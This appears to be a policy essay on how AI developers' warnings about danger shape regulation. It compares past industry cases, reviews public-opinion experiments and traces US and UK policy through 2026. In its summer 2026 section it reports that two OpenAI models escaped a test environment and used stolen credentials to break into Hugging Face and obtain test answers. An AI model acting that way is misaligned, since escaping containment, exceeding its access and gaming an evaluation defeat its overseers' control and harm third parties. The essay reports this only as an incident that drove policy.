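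Two smaller competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, saying it would put them at a disadvantage. Analysts thought its limits on advertising would protect Marlboro, Philip Morris's best-known brand. Barker, who considered the bill an example of regulatory capture, was not sure this advantage explained the split between the companies, because less advertising would probably shrink the whole market. The rivals' opposition was still useful to Philip Morris. One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that the opposition would keep the bill from looking "pro-tobacco".

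Barker notes that the American Lung Association's chief lobbyist was cynical at first but came to believe that Philip Morris had changed its aims. The documents are better evidence than the lobbyist's impression, but there are fewer of them after 2001, so they cannot explain why the company later accepted stricter terms.

Tobacco companies kept fighting the law after it passed. A federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first picture warnings in 2012. The agency wrote new ones in 2020, but further lawsuits were still delaying them in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

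### Facebook's call for internet rules

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, asked for new regulation of harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (letting people move their data between services). In Facebook's *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (2019), he said companies should not have to judge speech and political advertising on their own. He admitted much less danger than the biologists or Philip Morris had. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, called his request a huge shift and linked it to the EU's new privacy law and to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data.

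Zuckerberg wanted more countries to adopt privacy rules like the EU's. Facebook already had to follow those rules in Europe, so following them elsewhere would probably have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor that had never operated in Europe. He did not propose breaking up large technology companies.

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. Congress passed no general privacy law in the five years after Zuckerberg's article. He deserves no credit or blame for either result, since the EU was regulating technology companies before he asked. In the United States, his request did Facebook little harm, because the company could praise regulation in general while Congress failed to agree on any.

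### Which of these conditions apply to AI

The outcome seems to have depended most on whether the company had another product to sell, whether outsiders had evidence of harm, and whether a regulator could already act.

| Case | Replacement product | Outside evidence of harm | Existing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Not needed, since safer methods allowed the work to go on | None, and later findings were reassuring | NIH, for laboratories it funded |
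| CFCs | Unfinished, but large producers expected to develop it | Measured ozone loss | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Cigarettes | "Reduced-risk" cigarettes with unproven benefits | Decades of medical research | FDA, but without legal power until 2009 |
| Facebook | None | Misuse of users' data | Privacy regulators in Europe |
| Frontier AI | Possibly a safer model | Incidents, but no catastrophe | No US agency that can block a model |

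The ozone case met all three conditions to some degree and produced the strictest rules. There was far more evidence of deaths from tobacco, yet the tobacco law came decades later and forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes. One likely reason is that DuPont had less to lose than Philip Morris. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales, by Smith's figures, whereas cigarettes were Philip Morris's core business.

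On this point Anthropic and OpenAI are more like Philip Morris, because they depend on selling the models they warn about, while Google and Meta have other large businesses. A developer may well support a rule that moves customers to a safer model it can sell, as DuPont did with substitutes, but it has more reason to resist a rule that would stop it from selling frontier models at all.

The evidence about AI catastrophes is closer to the evidence about recombinant DNA in 1975, when experts warned of something that had not happened, than to the evidence about ozone. The cyberattacks that alarmed Amodei were real but did little damage. Outsiders could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission, whereas much of the evidence about dangerous behavior in unreleased models comes from the developers' own tests. A legislator who distrusts the companies therefore has less independent evidence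 to rely on. If independent evaluators confirm the danger, developers may accept stricter rules, as DuPont did in 1988. If the danger starts to look smaller, developers may turn against the laws they asked for, as some biologists did.

DuPont preferred a treaty partly because the EPA might otherwise have imposed a faster CFC phase-out in the United States alone. No federal agency poses that threat to AI developers, although state legislatures do to some extent. The government also cannot control private AI laboratories through research grants, as the NIH did with biologists.

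DuPont also wanted protection from foreign competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company backed the treaty only after US officials assured it that European producers would not gain an advantage. No treaty gives AI developers a similar assurance about their competitors in China.

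## Do warnings from developers change what the public wants?

A developer's warning could affect the law by changing what voters want. Lennard and other critics fear that people who worry about extinction may worry less about biased software or lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made this objection in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

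### Extinction and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the objection on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, which was either AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how much it would matter.

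The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The larger third study found no such drop. Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

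This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions only right after people finished reading, and they did not test whether a company's warning has a different effect from anyone else's.

Their experiments also don't measure how lawmakers spend their time. A voter can worry about engineered viruses and facial recognition at once, but a committee can't spend the same hearing on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect on regulators' attention and on funding remains an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this version of the objection too, because executives may be prominent in policy debates for reasons unrelated to extinction, and companies also show concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. Settling the question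 would require examining the record of hearings and bills.

### What moves people to act

People can fear something without doing anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most move them to act, for example by writing to a representative or signing a petition. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

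This method ranks themes against each other, so one has to come last. The extinction messages might still have persuaded people, but the test couldn't measure this because it had no comparison group that saw no message. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the score for mental health. The winning theme may not produce much political pressure, because people in focus groups tended to see retraining for a new job as their own responsibility.

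Two polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that more people now worry about catastrophic risks, or at least that the wording of the question affects the answers. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44% of respondents named safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. But that category combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The public may therefore be more receptive to developers' warnings about criminals using their models than to warnings about losing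 control of them.

### Who gives the warning

Researchers have hardly tested whether the same warning works better from a company, a scientist or an official. The most relevant evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which covers focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to messages.

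In its first script, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the appeal to these executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. The new script was much more persuasive. Many participants were horrified and stopped treating the future risks as fearmongering.

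Focus groups are small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. The incident may therefore not fully explain the result. Still, the result fits the history of CFCs, in which measurements of the ozone layer moved DuPont and governments further than predictions had. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including federal testing and incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

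People can also believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that Musk's statements about AI's dangers resonated with many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. Distrust of the industry was already widespread when Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

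In a Navigator Research poll, 48% of respondents put experts from outside government and the industry among the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, while 21% included AI companies. A developer's warning would probably persuade more people if such experts confirmed it, although Navigator measured trust and did not test persuasion.

### Support for particular rules

A warning might increase support for one kind of rule more than another. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans read either no article or one of three articles about catastrophic risk. One article was frightening, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce the risk, and a third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the share who rated the risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%.

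All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. The hopeful article produced the highest average support, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support the agency, which suggests that a developer should propose a remedy along with its warning, as Amodei did. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses, and so advises caution about the results. Another feature of the articles could also explain the differences.

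For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals, shown in December 2025, varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The other two features each made about a quarter as much difference.

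The preference for safety was strong in the United States, Britain and Germany but not statistically significant in China. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, but this correlation does not prove that a warning would make people want stricter rules. Trust in technology companies had no clear link to support for regulation, so distrust of developers does not explain why most people want it.

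### Safety and the race with China

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would help China, so a safety warning has to compete with that argument. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports an early experiment that compared the effects of the two messages. Some Americans read an article quoting a national security official who wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one quoting Musk on the danger that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar article quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

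Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%. The articles differed in both speaker and wording, so it is unclear which mattered. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, not rules for companies.

More recent polls put the trade-off into a single question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

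In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was of little or no importance. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. No poll question reproduces a real campaign, in which a voter may hear the argument about China many times and the argument for safety once.

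### Experiments on lawmakers

Very few experiments include lawmakers. The largest is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received a story, expert information or a plain description of the think tank, and the emails emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

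The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar. Compared with the plain description, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about competition and emails about ethics also did equally well. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more.

So a warning does not have to be about national rivalry to get a legislator's attention. But none of the emails warned of a catastrophe or came from an AI company, and clicking on a link is a much smaller commitment than voting for a bill.

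In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose between the surveys, and by the second, most Republicans favored it. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and the heads of the major AI companies signed the statement on extinction during the second. Hatz and colleagues cannot separate the effects of these events on officials' opinions from other influences.

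### Broad support and weak pressure

Most Americans already want more AI regulation. In Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, 66% wanted more and only 12% wanted less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, shows that the exact figure depends on the question. The group surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, using online panels that people choose to join.

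| Question | Chose or supported the stricter rule | Chose the alternative or opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

Support is already so high that further warnings have little room to increase it, but they may do more to make people see AI as a priority. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Opinions about AI itself moved less. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026),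 and Quinnipiac found 53% in September. The developers' warnings came in the same months as the Hugging Face incident and the midterm campaign, so they may explain only part of the rise in attention.

Even at 21%, AI was far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose. Voters who want AI regulation may still choose a candidate for other reasons, so a lawmaker who votes against an AI bill loses only the supporters who care enough to switch. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

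Opponents of a bill can also appeal to distrust of government. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew finding that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Participants in the Engagious groups shared this doubt. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly.

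Voters seldom follow the details of a bill, but companies do, and they can also spend money on elections. Lawmakers' proposals can differ widely from what voters want. For example, members of Congress keep proposing to preempt state AI laws, though only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI.

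## Have developers' warnings put AI on lawmakers' agenda?

Voters put little pressure on lawmakers over AI, but developers can warn officials directly. The warning alone doesn't determine whether officials act, because a legislature or president can deal with only a few of the problems people raise.

### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of how governments choose those problems. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes its three "streams", which mostly run independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and advocates develop proposals, sometimes long before any official wants one. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When a recognized problem, a workable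 proposal and political will come together, a "policy window" opens and the government can act.

Accidents and crises often open these windows, but not always. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a striking event depends on whether people already care about the subject, whether the cause and harm are clear, and whether organized groups are ready to use the event. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has solved the first, so advocates may need a proposal ready in advance.

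Getting onto the agenda does not guarantee a law. In a later version of the theory, a proposal must also get through a second window, when officials decide on it and when vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter more. Developers can supply warnings and draft bills, but they have much less control over who wins elections.

If warnings were enough to put AI on the agenda, officials would act soon after hearing them and would cite them. Officials who had been waiting for a demonstration or an accident would cite that instead. Their stated reasons are imperfect evidence because they may have undisclosed ones, but the stated reasons are public and dated.

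### 2023: a summit and an executive order

The best-known warnings came after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could try, in November 2022. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go quite wrong and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but so did many academics, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The companies therefore weren't solely responsible for its influence.

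Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, openly linked the warnings to his own decisions. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given that October, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement and said leaders have a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks. He also drew on other sources. The government published its own analysis on the day of the speech, with an assessment from the intelligence agencies.

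Yet in the same speech Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. He announced a government institute to test new models, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". A week later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries promised to work together on "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI, according to *Vance, in First Foreign Speech, Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025), but the promise was not binding. The warnings helped to produce a summit and a testing body in Britain, but no law.

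President Joe Biden went somewhat further two days before the summit opened. His executive order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which no known model had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The order did not let officials block a model, so it was weaker than the licensing Altman had proposed five months earlier.

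The introduction to the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and national security. Biden did not base his case on extinction or on the companies' warnings. One of the order's eight principles covers standardized safety evaluations, and others cover workers, civil rights and privacy. Kingdon's three conditions were all present. ChatGPT had made the problem visible, the president wanted to act, and he could impose a reporting rule without Congress. The license Altman proposed needed a new statute, which Congress did not pass.

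### 2025: the policy reverses

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he issued his own, which effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. That June the Commerce Department changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of Sunak's testing body, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

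Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris in February, saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* quotes him as saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also said that industry leaders who talked about AI replacing workers "really miss the point", as quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

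Amodei kept warning about lost jobs and catastrophic risks, and more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology.

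The events of 2025 are therefore evidence against the simple claim that warnings lead to rules. Biden's order was already in force when the new officials revoked it, so a lack of proposals cannot explain why the warnings failed. The politics had changed, and the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order. The warnings of 2025 therefore probably did not cause the reversal, even though Vance used them to justify it.

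Two things complicate the test. First, the companies no longer agreed with one another, if they ever had. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Second, the reversal was at the federal level, while California and New York adopted laws on frontier developers that same year with Anthropic's support. A later section covers how those laws were adopted.

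### April 2026: a model that could find software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could beat human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave the model only to selected companies and organizations so they could fix their systems first. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure the banks were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

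Anthropic was an unlikely company to influence this administration. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products after it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. The two sides were still in court. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had accused the company of fearmongering, asked on a podcast whether the Mythos announcement was a tactic. He concluded that it was "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, and then at combining several bugs into an attack.

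Officials could also check the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Sunak had announced under a different name, tested Mythos and called it a step up from earlier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do as much, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so officials no longer had to rely on one company's word about the danger.

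This comparison is about the closest thing to an experiment in this history. Anthropic warned the same administration in 2025 and in 2026, and officials listened only the second time, when they had a model to test, even though relations had worsened. The warning still mattered, because officials knew about the model from Anthropic, and the company made itself more believable by holding back a product it could have sold widely. Some industry experts still suspected a marketing ploy.

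Other worries may have contributed, such as a backlash against data centers that, Platformer notes, was putting Trump at odds with his own voters. But the officials first warned banks and looked for software flaws, which fits a fear of cyberattacks much better than a fear of angry voters.

By early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test theirs. The center dated from the worries of 2023, and the administration had renamed it to play down safety, but it still existed when officials wanted a body to do the testing. A warning can therefore have an effect years later, even under a government that at first rejected it.

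### From the agenda to an order

The proposal lost much of its strength before Trump signed it. Executives had planned to attend a signing ceremony on May 21, but Trump canceled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Meanwhile, Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the slow progress, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

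Trump signed a nearly identical version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, without a ceremony on June 2. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from up to 90 in the May draft. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory license. It cites "new national security considerations" arising from AI's capabilities but does not mention the developers' warnings.

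O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The new version was weaker than Biden's in one respect, since his reporting rule had been mandatory. By then, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, developers were driving the national debate on AI and cybersecurity. Although they could get officials to discuss Mythos, a few other technology executives could still persuade the president to hold off signing.

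Ten days later, without any new law, the Commerce Department took a much stricter step and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department cited a security concern that it did not disclose at the time. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They lifted the last controls on June 30. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

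Amodei had wanted a statute to give the government the power to block models. His June essay proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), with safeguards against political favoritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described this as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Within weeks, the government had used the power to block on his company without those safeguards. A developer that persuades officials its models are dangerous cannot count on getting the remedy it prefers.

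### Summer 2026: rogue agents and a letter

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials to get the answers to the test they were taking. Amodei later cited the incident in his call for a slowdown. Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI's word was not the only evidence. The incident also fitted Birkland's conditions well: it had an identifiable cause and victim, Mythos had already made officials nervous, and advocacy groups were ready. On July 30 one such group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), told Trump in a public letter that nobody could have asked for "a clearer warning shot".

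The companies' employees had spoken up two days earlier, on July 28, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way*, and more than 1,300 by September. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that because the companies compete with each other, the signatories wanted someone neutral to check that everyone was slowing down together.

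Unlike the warnings of departing employees, this letter was close to company policy, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Officials who called for action afterward cited the incident. Five Democratic U.S. senators wrote to the administration on August 3 that it "cannot be passive" after OpenAI's models broke into another company's network. They did not mention the employees' letter. They asked for a public framework set by statute, partly because June's sudden restrictions might push customers toward Chinese models. A month later, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*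 (2026), which opens with the agents' cheating and hacking and calls their behavior a warning shot. The table lists these statements alongside the federal actions from earlier in the year.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What they cited |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Warned the heads of large banks | Mythos and similar future models |
| June 2 | Set up a voluntary review of new models | AI capabilities and national security |
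| June 12 | Barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | A security concern, later described as a jailbreak |
| August 3 | Five senators asked for a federal statute | The Hugging Face break-in and the unpredictable restrictions |
| September 3 | State sponsors called for urgency | AI agents that cheated and hacked companies |

Officials did not give concerns about jobs, children or electricity bills as their main reason in any of these cases, although such concerns had more influence on other AI legislation. They also did not usually cite a warning about the future. The July letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it could not have alerted anyone to it. At most, officials learned from the letter how the people building the models interpreted the break-in.

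The letter also lacked a ready proposal. Its signatories said the tools for pacing AI did not exist, and they left the method open. Kingdon's theory would predict a lot of attention and little action, which is roughly what happened at first. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the hack, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. But on September 8 Bessent, who had reacted quickly to Mythos, ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Three weeks later the leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which a later section discusses along with the bills in Congress.

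### Whether the warnings push other harms aside

Survey experiments have not settled whether warnings about catastrophe draw governments' attention away from present harms. Computer Weekly reported that a panel of experts in London complained that this was happening in October 2023, just before Sunak's speech. Britain's £100 million taskforce, which concentrated on threats to public safety and global security, fits their complaint. Khanal and colleagues, whose research Signé summarizes, argue more broadly that large technology companies promote some issues, such as the regulation of generative AI, over others, such as the ethics of AI.

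Some later government actions fit this complaint. Sunak had promised that his institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025, a new British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Trump's order of June 2026 covers cybersecurity but not discrimination or job losses.

The timing, though, makes it hard to blame warnings of extinction for crowding out concern about bias. Biden's order, which followed the most prominent warnings, also covered workers, civil rights and privacy. The Trump administration then dropped those protections along with the safety tests, while its officials mocked talk of catastrophe. If the warnings had been crowding out concern about bias, that concern should have recovered in Washington once officials stopped heeding them, but it did not.

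Lawmakers may also neglect ethical problems for their own reasons. A 2024 study by Schiff, which Signé also summarizes, compared public attention to AI on social media with congressional attention. The public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic effects, but not on its ethical implications.

Developers do talk about some present harms. Amodei's June essay proposes wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and he says AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices that their data centers cause. But he calls public hostility to data centers "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". People who live beside a data center might disagree if their main concern is their power bill.

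## What do developers lobby for once rules are being written?

Once lawmakers decide to regulate AI, they have to settle what a rule will require, whom it will cover and who will enforce it. Developers that give similar warnings in public may want very different rules. Researchers have studied the lobbying over these details indirectly, through interviews, news reports and the comments companies file with federal agencies.

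### Which arguments companies use

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

The experts brought up agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. They described companies setting the agenda by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that safety and innovation conflict. They also counted the companies' own safety policies as agenda-setting, because lawmakers might copy these instead of starting from what the public needs.

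Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all, while Sacks and other critics of Anthropic fear that companies will get rules so heavy that newcomers cannot compete. Only three experts discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. A company can back a rule while its trade association opposes it. According to a congressional staffer, trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

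These interviews show what informed people believed, and the developers had no chance to respond. The interviews took place before any US state had passed a law on frontier developers. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by then.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count the tactics companies use. The researchers, from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, listed 27 tactics, ranging from lobbying to ignoring existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from the researchers' own collection. The other 75 were Reuters reports published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

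The articles contained 249 instances of the tactics. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest came third.

The totals depend heavily on judgment. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no tactic in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but 3% of the Reuters reports. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers say they cannot show that attempts at capture caused citizens to lose influence.

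Both studies suggest that companies argue against regulation more often than they argue for it on safety grounds. But neither is a fair count of how often companies use safety arguments. Birhane and colleagues recorded the arguments that accompanied capture, so they might not have counted a company that asked for stricter rules because its models were dangerous. One of the 27 tactics they identified, "ethics washing", covers companies that pose as guardians of safety without doing much about it, but applying that label requires judging whether a company is sincere. The articles they analyzed also end a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they miss the period when developers' warnings were most prominent.

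### What companies tell regulators

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before making the rule final. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can interpret.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking its accuracy against 101 comments they had marked by hand. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and more legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude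 that there is little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture.

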